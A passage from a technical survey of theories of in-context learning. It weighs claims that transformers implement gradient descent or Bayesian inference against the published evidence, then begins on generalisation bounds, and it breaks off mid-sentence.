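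Adding a second head solves most of the problem. For $x=3$, one head uses a tenth of the original scores, 0.3 and 0.6, and the other uses their negatives. The heads' outputs are 3.149 and 2.851, which differ by 0.298. The output matrix can scale this difference up because a difference of two averages is not an average. Multiplying the difference by 20 gives 5.96 for $x=3$ and 3.99 for $x=2$. This works because $e^s\approx1+s$ when $s$ is small, so the difference grows almost in proportion to the new input, as a linear model's prediction should.

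Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer with one softmax head could not match gradient descent, but a layer with two heads came much closer. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how this arrangement develops from random weights. The heads separated into a positive and a negative group with scores of nearly equal size, and their output weights summed to about zero. A single head instead learned to average the examples' answers, weighted by their similarity to the new input.

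The two-head layer performs a slightly different step from before. Subtracting one head from the other also removes the averages of the inputs and answers, and He and colleagues call the result debiased gradient descent. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.2, the ordinary step predicts 3.0 and the debiased step only 0.3. The predictions differ this much because both inputs are positive. The experiments used inputs centred on zero, for which removing the averages matters much less.

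### One transformer or every language model

These results leave open what a chatbot does with the examples in its prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that researchers had been combining two hypotheses:

- For a given task, some weights make a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent.
- For any well-defined task, in-context learning in any transformer pretrained on unlabelled data, such as ordinary text, is equivalent to gradient descent.

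The construction proves an instance of the existence claim. Inferring the pretraining claim from it would be drift, because that claim has a different quantifier and covers other tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues partly encouraged that inference by stating their hypothesis for transformers trained on "auto-regressive tasks", which include predicting the next word, but they also expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

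One can think that language models do something like gradient descent in context without accepting the pretraining claim in full. Shen and colleagues conceded that their version might be too strong and that a more reasonable one might restrict the tasks or the number of examples, but they could not say which restrictions to choose. The restrictions matter because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every model and every task, but not the more modest claims.

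Deutch, Magar and colleagues observed in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that "gradient descent" was also ambiguous. In the construction, gradient descent adjusts a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the calculation. Dai and colleagues (2023) instead claimed that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights of the language model itself. Evidence against one claim need not count against the other.

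### The evidence from LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues' first objection concerns the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on prompts made of regression examples and tested them on more prompts of the same form. A language model trains on text that nobody has arranged into input–answer pairs, and its few-shot ability appears as a by-product. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the theorem by Ahn and colleagues, which concerns the best weights for regression prompts.

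The construction puts an input and its answer into one vector, while in text they are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens and found signs that the first layer copied each answer to the position of its input, after which the second layer took one gradient step. This copying resembles the first stage of an induction head, but it moved information from a later token to an earlier one, which is impossible with causal attention. A language model would have to copy the input forward to the answer instead.

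Shen and colleagues then compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers. If the input and the answer each take up 4,096 numbers, the construction's key and query matrices are more than 99.99% zeros, and its value matrix is about 75% zeros. In LLaMA-7B, a much smaller share of the weights was close to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. The matrix that keeps a first coordinate and erases a second has three zeros among its four entries. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes

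$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no zeros at all. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that their weights are not unique, since only certain products of the matrices affect the output. A language model could therefore perform the same step with dense matrices.

A better objection is that the output matrix contains $\eta/N$, but a trained network's weights are fixed while $N$ changes from prompt to prompt. If the prompt includes both examples twice, the average loss is the same, so gradient descent still predicts 3.0, but the layer built for two examples now outputs 6.0. Softmax attention avoids this because its attention weights always sum to one. He et al. found that softmax layers handled prompts longer than those in training, whereas linear attention had difficulty. So the objection counts against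 the linear construction as a model of real attention, but not against gradient descent with softmax.

Finally, Shen and colleagues compared how LLaMA-7B behaved under in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave it between one and eight examples from four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, and compared the ten most probable tokens from each version. In-context learning and fine-tuning agreed less than in-context learning did with itself when the examples were reordered.

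But they also compared fine-tuned models with one another, using different learning rates and amounts of training, and most of these pairs had little overlap either. So by this measure, even two runs of gradient descent often fail to count as equivalent. The comparison does show that these fine-tuning runs are poor substitutes for a prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on news articles, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer.

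The test was less informative for the small implicit model. Shen and colleagues listed as a limitation that they could not search every subset of LLaMA-7B's weights for one that might act as this model. They chose to fine-tune the value matrix because the starting weights $W_0$ appear there in the construction. But the construction leaves that matrix unchanged when it processes a prompt, so fine-tuning it is at best an indirect test. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

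### What the order of the examples excludes

Shen and colleagues also argued that in-context learning is not gradient descent, because the order of the examples affects one but not the other. Gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before taking a step, so their order makes no difference. Language models give different answers when the same examples are reordered.

The argument is valid for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples in every step, whether it adjusts the whole model or a small implicit one. It does not exclude stochastic gradient descent that takes one example at a time. With the original two examples, the order would not affect the prediction, because both lie exactly on a line through zero. If we change (2, 4) to (2, 5) and take one step of size 0.2 per example, the prediction for $x=3$ is 6.24 when (1, 2) comes first and 6.00 when (2, 5) comes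 first. Deutch and colleagues made the same reply, and noted that Dai and colleagues had applied gradient descent sequentially.

Shen and colleagues anticipated this. Using eight examples in ten different orders, they found that LLaMA-7B's answers varied more with the order of the prompt than with the order of training under stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common refinement of it. However, the size of the training-order effect depends on the settings. In the example above, cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.02 shrinks the gap between the two orders from 0.24 to 0.0024. Their result is therefore evidence against sequential gradient descent only with the settings they tried.

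The construction itself can also depend on the order of the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues let all the examples attend to one another, but most language models use causal attention. Ding and colleagues kept the constructed weights and made the attention causal. With one layer, order still doesn't matter, because the new input comes last and attends to every example. Order matters from the second layer on, because the errors that remain at each example depend on which examples came before it. The following table applies their formulas to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5) with $x=3$.

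| Layers | All examples attend to one another | Causal, (1, 2) first | Causal, (2, 5) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 5.70 | 5.64 |
| Unlimited | 7.20 | 7.50 | 6.00 |

Full attention converges to 7.20, the prediction of the line through zero with the smallest squared error. The causal version converges to a line that fits the last example perfectly. Ding and colleagues proved that the causal version converges to the same result as online gradient descent, which takes one example at a time, with step sizes that never shrink, so it may miss the best line however many examples it is given. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theories about language models, reports the same conclusion.

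The order argument therefore fails against the form of the construction most relevant to language models, which has causal attention and at least two layers. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that real causal models are more sensitive to order than models whose examples can all attend to one another, and suggests that the attention restriction may be the reason. This sensitivity is consistent with online gradient descent, but also with many other algorithms that process examples from left to right.

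### Untrained models that look like learners

Dai and colleagues supported the fine-tuning claim with measurements on language models of realistic size. They tested whether examples in the prompt changed the output of each attention layer in a similar direction to fine-tuning on the same examples. Deutch and colleagues repeated these measurements on the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and found two problems.

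The first problem was in the measure, which rescaled the vectors before comparing them. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 on this measure, when they should score about 0. When they removed the rescaling, the average score over six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also ran the test on models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. On the corrected measure, the trained model averaged 0.086 over five datasets and the untrained one 0.088, so training did not produce the similarity that the measure detects. The result was less clear for a measure based on attention scores. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

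Deutch and colleagues also gave a structural reason to doubt the fine-tuning claim. Gradient descent changes an early layer based on what later layers do with its output, but when a network processes a prompt, information from later layers isn't available to earlier ones. The researchers tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer using only information available at that layer. It resembled in-context learning more closely, with average scores of 0.17 instead of 0.10 on the corrected measure and 0.34 instead of 0.27 on the attention measure. These scores are still low, and the researchers could not rule out unrelated causes for the improvement, such as the larger updates this version makes.

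The small implicit model in the original construction avoids the structural problem because its gradient is a short formula that one attention layer can compute without information from later layers.

### When everything is gradient descent

Later theorists brought the mathematics closer to real transformers, partly by widening what counts as gradient descent. Cheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that attention with certain non-linear scores can perform functional gradient descent, which adjusts a whole function instead of a list of weights. One step adds

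$$\eta\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i,x)$$

to the current prediction $f(x)$, where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. If $k(x_i,x)$ is the ordinary product of the inputs, this is linear regression again, apart from the division by $N$.

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended this to softmax attention and to classification, which is closer to choosing the next token than regression is. They showed that, for input vectors of length one, a softmax head can perform one step of functional gradient descent with a kernel that decreases with distance. The step size is inversely proportional to the total similarity between the new input and the examples, so it is smaller when many examples lie nearby. The averaging that limited the worked example to 4 matters less here, because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. On artificial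 classification problems, trained softmax layers behaved much like the constructed ones and outperformed linear attention.

This is a real result about softmax, but it changes the meaning of "gradient descent". Ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model, which is then used for every input. Here the step size depends on the input, so each input gets its own update. In the worked example, the output of 3.9 showed that softmax does not reproduce the ordinary gradient step. With the layer's calculation unchanged, the same 3.9 counts as a gradient step if we allow an exponential kernel and a step size chosen for $x=3$.

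Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, went further, with a theorem that places no restriction on the attention layer. Suppose that attention outputs the number 2 for the new input alone and 5 when the examples are present, and that the next layer multiplies by 3. With the examples, the result is 15. We would get the same result without the examples if the multiplier were 7.5. In general, if the examples change the attention output from $a$ to $a+\delta$ and the next layer has weights $W$, the smallest change to $W$ with the same effect is

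$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The equivalence is exact, and in a ten-layer network the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Dherin and colleagues state that the network never computes $\Delta W$, which is part of a different calculation with the same output.

They also show that adding tokens to the prompt one by one produces a sequence of such changes, which can be written as gradient descent. But any sequence of changes can be written this way. A change $G$ is a gradient step of size $h$ if we define the loss as $-\operatorname{trace}(G^{\top}W)/h$, whose gradient is $-G/h$. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, and add that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. So the statement that a prompt acts on a transformer by gradient descent is vacuous on its own, since it would also be true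 of a random network reading random tokens.

How much the gradient descent description tells us depends on the loss. For linear attention with suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues recover the squared error on the examples, as in the original construction. For softmax attention, they rely on an experiment in which the implied weight changes stayed closely aligned with those from fine-tuning. The network in this experiment, which they call "pretrained", had been trained on linear regression, not text.

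Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to later layers, to every position in the prompt and to networks with normalisation. They too tested the result on linear regression and left large models for later work.

### What is still open for language models

The original claim has held up well as a result about the architecture, and the evidence for it does not depend on how language models behave. One layer of linear attention can take an exact gradient step on a linear regression, and training on regression problems produces the weights needed for this. Two softmax heads can approximate a closely related step.

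For models trained on text, the evidence rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and full-batch gradient descent, and gives good reasons to doubt that prompting resembles fine-tuning the whole model. It is still unclear whether some attention heads, on some tasks, improve a small implicit model step by step. To test this, researchers would have to specify the implicit model and its loss in advance, then look for that model's predictions inside a language model and check that changing them changes the answer.

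Recent work on pretrained weights offers only hints. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) found that in language models the eigenvalues of products of attention matrices fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of each product's effect. Eigenvalues are a better basis than the number of zeros for comparing real weights with constructed ones, because they do not change when we rotate the coordinates. The simplest construction requires half of the eigenvalues of the key–query product to be equal and the rest to be zero. But preconditioned gradient descent allows unequal eigenvalues, so a rapid fall neither confirms nor rules out gradient descent. The paper itself uses the finding to explain how linear attention can imitate softmax attention.

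Shen and colleagues suggested a competing explanation for why a handful of examples in the prompt helps a language model so much more than fine-tuning on them does. Like Wies and colleagues, they proposed that the model may mainly recognise the task from the examples and then rely on what it learned about the task in pretraining.

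## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most probable continuation. Biographies often give a nationality after a name, and the examples suggest that this text does the same. The natural informal description is that the model has worked out which task it faces, but this does not specify what the model does while several tasks still fit the examples.

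*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave a precise answer. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. A Bayesian forecast averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

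### A hidden concept behind each text

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as the order in which biographies present their facts. Each document begins with a random draw of a concept from a prior $p(\theta)$. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each, then produces the text. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. A model that has learned this distribution predicts

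$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta .$$

Suppose there are only two concepts, name followed by nationality and name followed by occupation, and they are equally probable at first. If each example is five times as probable under the nationality concept as under the occupation concept, two examples make the nationality concept 25 times as probable as the other, a posterior of about 0.96. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.5 under the nationality concept and 0.01 under the occupation concept, its predicted probability is $0.96\times0.5+0.04\times0.01\approx0.48$.

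The main theorem says that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable output becomes the most probable correct answer. It assumes that:

- training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, with one concept per document;
- the language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly;
- the prompt's concept belongs to the training family, and the prior rules out no concept in that family;
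- the examples are independent and equally long, with a delimiter such as a line break between them that does not strongly favour any concept;
- each example starts roughly as training text does after a delimiter;
- every move between hidden states is possible under the right concept, so that an unnatural jump such as "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" doesn't have zero probability;
- each example carries more evidence for the right concept, against every rival, than these unnatural jumps can obscure.

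Assuming that the model learns its training distribution exactly already makes it Bayesian. The conditional probabilities of a mixture are posterior averages, so any model that predicts the mixture perfectly must produce them, whatever its architecture. The theorem adds that, in the limit of many examples, the model's top answer is the one the right concept gives, even though prompts look unlike training documents. It does not show that the probabilities match too.

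Xie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, but in-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. LSTMs did better than transformers, so in-context learning on this text does not require attention. On the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the largest transformer 84.7%. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

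### What a Bayesian must forecast for a coin

A sequence is exchangeable if all its reorderings are equally probable. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, because seven heads and three tails are equally probable in any order. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster treats an endless sequence as exchangeable exactly when its forecasts match those of a Bayesian who assumes the observations are independent given a hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias.

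Such a Bayesian must also satisfy the martingale property. For observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and every $k\ge1$,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

After ten flips, the learner must make the same forecast for flip 100 as for flip 11, because the same unknown bias governs both and the learner has no further information about either.

With a uniform prior on the bias, the forecast after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Seven heads in ten flips give $8/12=2/3$. One more flip will change this to $9/13$ if it lands heads and $8/13$ if it lands tails, but the expected value is

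$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{26}{39}=\tfrac23 .$$

Suppose instead that the forecast would move to 0.72 after heads and 0.63 after tails. The expected forecast after the flip would then be 0.69, so the learner would become more confident of heads just by imagining a flip. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call this "introspective hallucination" and test language models for it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

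### The tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data: coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads; numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1; and short patient records stating whether each patient had a fever and a disease. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For coins and numbers, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations and stated that they were independent draws from one distribution. The model then continued the list 200 times per setting.

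They computed three statistics from these continuations and compared them with the results for a reference Bayesian learner:

- $T_1$ is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half. If 66% of the simulated flips are heads in the first half and 72% in the second, $T_1=-0.06$. For a Bayesian it should be about zero.
- $T_2$ checks whether a simulated value is related to the next value in the same way as to a later one. This too should be about zero.
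- $T_3$ measures uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and $T_3$ is the width of the middle half of these estimates. It should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer.

When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models simulated 25 more, most models stayed within the Bayesian learner's 95% range on $T_1$ and $T_2$. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common with 100 simulated flips, and in an even longer test of the open models, the simulated flips kept shifting towards 1. The pattern remained when Falck and colleagues allowed a margin for harmless deviations, which was 0.002 for 50 flips.

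On normal data with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. But GPT-3.5's forecasts varied too little, with a variance of 0.711. A Bayesian's would have a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise in the data. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference. In the coin test of uncertainty, $T_3$ shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

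Falck and colleagues concluded that their evidence falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### What the tests refuted

No test could refute the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference unless we limit the hypotheses. Any language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. If we treat that whole distribution as the only hypothesis and give it a prior probability of 1, the model's predictions are Bayesian by definition. Falck and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a narrower claim, that models predict like a Bayesian who has a well-behaved prior and treats the examples as exchangeable.

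Xie and colleagues made a slightly different claim. In a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one example affects the start of the next, so even a perfect Bayesian can be somewhat sensitive to order. Falck and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but pointed out that the 2021 proof relies on treating the examples as nearly independent. Also in their favour, they stated in their prompts that the draws were independent, so a Bayesian who believed the prompt would have ignored the order.

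The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the variance of 0.711, which doesn't depend on errors building up over many steps. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and in 63% of those of 100. Falck and colleagues gave this argument as a reason to keep continuations short.

None of this refutes the informal claim, because working out the task doesn't require averaging over tasks. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, formalise the same intuition with maximum likelihood, which picks the single parameter value that best fits the examples and uses no prior. They prove that the expected error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The two formalisations differ most when there are few examples. After a single flip that lands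 heads, maximum likelihood gives the next flip a probability of 1 of landing heads, while the Bayesian method gives 2/3. After seven heads in ten flips, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.67.

### Bayesian with a discount

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models start out biased towards heads and that example flips correct this much better than a sentence stating the coin's bias. They then showed each model 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the forecasts, so they added a discount $\gamma$ that shrinks the old counts at every flip:

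$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Each bracket is 1 if the flip landed that way and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary rule. The best-fitting $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a shorter horizon, but explicitly don't claim that the models are Bayesian. The discount matters a lot. The table applies the rule to seven heads and three tails, starting from a uniform prior.

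| Discount $\gamma$ | Forecast if the tails come first | Forecast if the tails come last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 0.31 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |

Discounting earlier flips is sensible when the coin may change, as this one did. But even for a fixed coin, the predictions of a forecaster with $\gamma=0.31$ depend mostly on the last flip or two.

The discounted rule nevertheless passes the martingale test. With $\alpha=8$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the forecast of 2/3 becomes 0.695 after heads and 0.610 after tails, so the expected value of the next forecast is still 2/3. The forecasts of a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable must have the martingale property, but forecasts can have it and still depend heavily on the order of the data.

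The same limitation affects a result in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues objected that tasks like generating random numbers are artificial, so they had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. This reverses the earlier pattern for coins, where short continuations passed and long ones failed. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Even a model that repeated its first answer forever would have perfectly stable averages.

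### Bayesian on average

In the most developed defence, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference. They ask instead how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian forecaster, and measure the extra loss in bits per prediction.

Suppose a Bayesian forecasts heads with probability 2/3, and a model gives a probability of 1/2 when the flips come in one order and 5/6 when they come in another. If the Bayesian's probabilities are right, the model's expected log loss is about 0.1 bits higher than the Bayesian's in either order. The average of the model's two forecasts is 2/3, which matches the Bayesian's forecast and so has no excess loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the excess loss from using a single order always equals the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a nonnegative amount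 that averaging would remove.

After 256 coin flips, the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.020 bits per prediction, and the one with 14 billion lost 0.011. Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. On a harder task, continuing a list of number pairs generated by a linear rule, the smaller model lost 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

Almost any sensible method agrees with the Bayesian one when there is plenty of data, so comparisons with few examples are more informative. When a symbol could take four values and the model had seen one example, the smaller model's order-averaged forecast was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies. This counts against maximum likelihood as a description of these models. But the models were about equally close to a rule that adds one to every count. That rule is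 Bayesian with a uniform prior, so the result doesn't show whether a model averages over hypotheses or just smooths its counts.

Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the order effect to positional encodings. When they gave every example in the prompt the same position numbers, the variance between orderings fell about 21-fold, although the loss rose slightly. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the task depended on order. In small networks trained from scratch, removing the encoding eliminated order effects. They conclude that the encoding is responsible, not the architecture, but this goes too far for language models. They built the small networks so that order could not matter without an encoding, whereas causal attention can make order matter on its own from the second layer onwards.

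### Theorems about training and attention

There are good reasons to expect training to push a network towards Bayesian forecasts. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study networks trained on regression prompts and split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{Bayes gap}+\text{posterior variance}.$$

After seven heads in ten flips, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is 0.0171, which is error that no forecaster can avoid. A forecast of 0.70 instead of 2/3 adds a Bayes gap of $0.033^2=0.0011$. The formula that adds these two terms holds for every forecaster, so it doesn't show that any of them is Bayesian. The substantial result is a proof that training shrinks the gap as prompts become longer and more numerous. The proof uses uniform attention, which weights all examples equally and so rules out sensitivity to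 their order.

Experiments with ordinary small transformers support the general idea. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that, on tasks where the posterior is known, such networks matched it to within 0.001 bits. As with gradient descent, however, these networks were trained on purpose-built tasks, so the results don't establish what a model trained on ordinary text does.

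Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, a paper from November, sets out conditions under which a softmax attention head computes a posterior mean. The hidden variable is the position $j$ that supplies the information. Suppose the query $q$ is that position's key $k_j$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2=\sqrt d$. Apart from terms that are the same for every position, the log-likelihood is

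$$-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt d}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the attention score. The second disappears if all keys have the same length and all positions have the same prior probability, or if the prior is proportional to $\exp(\|k_j\|^2/2\sqrt d)$. In either case, the attention weights equal the posterior probabilities. If each value vector is also the average information its position would supply, the head's output is a posterior mean.

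Such a prior exists for any set of keys, including those of an untrained network, so being able to read attention this way is no evidence about a particular model. The prior may also be odd. With $d=64$, it must give a key of length 8 about 20 times the probability of a key of length 4. And the hypotheses are about which position to read, not which task the prompt sets.

Chedid adds that a posterior mean inside the network doesn't guarantee a Bayesian final prediction. Transformers average first and apply non-linear steps afterwards, and this order can change the result. For example, if a value is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its mean is 0. A later layer that squares this mean returns 0, but squaring each value before averaging gives 1.

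### What "roughly Bayesian" still predicts

The claim that in-context learning is exactly Bayesian inference is easy to refute. A Bayesian who believes that the examples are independent draws makes the same forecast whatever their order, and adding examples sampled from that forecast doesn't change it on average. One clear violation of either property is enough to refute the claim, and researchers have found several.

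The claim that in-context learning is "roughly Bayesian" is consistent with these results because it allows some violations, but it predicts little until someone specifies the prior, the tasks and how large an error would count as failure. Fitting a separate discount to each model makes the claim even more flexible, because discounts as different as 0.31 and 0.91 both count as support. Chlon and colleagues do better by fixing the Bayesian reference and measuring the distance from it, but they do not specify how large that distance must be before a model stops being competitive with a Bayesian.

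Their own theorem allows a model with an average excess loss of only 0.02 bits per prediction to give forecasts that differ by up to about 17 percentage points (root mean square) between two random orderings of the same coin flips. This may be harmless in a chatbot, but Falck and colleagues were considering a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to simulate the rest before deciding whether to stop early. A difference of that size could change the company's decision, even though the order of the patients carries no information.

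## Generalisation as a bound on the gap between training and test error

A drug company that uses a language model in place of 50 unseen patients is relying on the model to generalise, but people use this word for several abilities. A model trained on millions of recipes may predict new recipes as accurately as the ones it was trained on. It may do a task it wasn't trained on, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list, or follow an instruction that combines familiar requests in a new way. It may also keep working when conditions change, for example when inputs are longer than any in training.

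Learning theory mostly studies the first of these abilities. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average error of a trained model $h$ on its $m$ training examples, and $R(h)$ its average error on the distribution the examples came from. The generalisation gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. If a spam filter misclassifies 2% of its training emails and 5% of emails from the same distribution, the gap is three percentage points.

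A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. A filter that guesses at random is wrong about half the time on both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split a language model's expected loss into the randomness of text itself, the model's remaining shortfall on its training text, and the gap. They note that when a model sees each text only a few times, the gap is usually tiny compared with the other two, a pattern theorists want to explain.

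### The bound for a finite list of models

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten correctly. Training carries the same risk, because it picks a model for its success on the training sample.

For a single model chosen before anyone draws the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. If the examples are independent and each error lies between 0 and 1, then

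$$\Pr\big[R(h)\ge \hat R(h)+t\big]\le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

If training chooses from a list of $|H|$ models, the chance that the sample is this misleading about any of them is at most $|H|\,e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

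Since it holds for all of them at once, it also holds for whichever one training picks.

With a million independent examples and $\delta=0.05$, a model described in a billion bits is one of up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities, and the square root is 18.6. The bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. For a model described in 100,000 bits, the square root is 0.19, so a training error of 5% would guarantee a true error of at most 24%. With this many examples, the bound can't rule out any error rate unless the description is smaller than about 2.9 million bits, or 0.36 megabytes.

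### Random labels

Neural networks were far larger than that and generalised anyway. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues made this harder to explain by giving the training images random labels. Convolutional networks fitted these labels too, although similar networks generalised well when trained on the real labels.

With ten classes and random labels, a network can be right on every training image and on only 10% of new ones, a gap of 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has to allow for this case, so it can't explain a gap of a few points on real labels. Many older bounds were of this kind, using VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which measure how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. The finite-class bound has the same weakness because it adds the same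 penalty for every model on the list.

### Counting bits instead of models

The repair is to divide the failure probability unequally. Before seeing the data, we give each model a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most one, and allow it a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. The argument above then gives

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} ,$$

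which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the countable hypothesis bound. Equal weights give back the finite-class bound. For a compression bound, we instead let the weight halve with every extra bit in the model's description. If the trained model compresses to a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$. The penalty now depends on the file that training produced, and no longer on how many other files it could have produced.

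This bound treats random and real labels differently. The image collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Anyone with the images and a network that has fitted random labels can recover the labels, so the network's description needs about 166,000 bits to hold them. The penalty is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\,\ln 10}{2\times50{,}000}}\approx1.07,$$

and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Real labels follow patterns, so a shorter description may be enough. Wilson reports a 2022 result that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters.

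PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a random choice among many. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain give in *Bound to Disagree* (2026), training produces a distribution $Q$ over models, and

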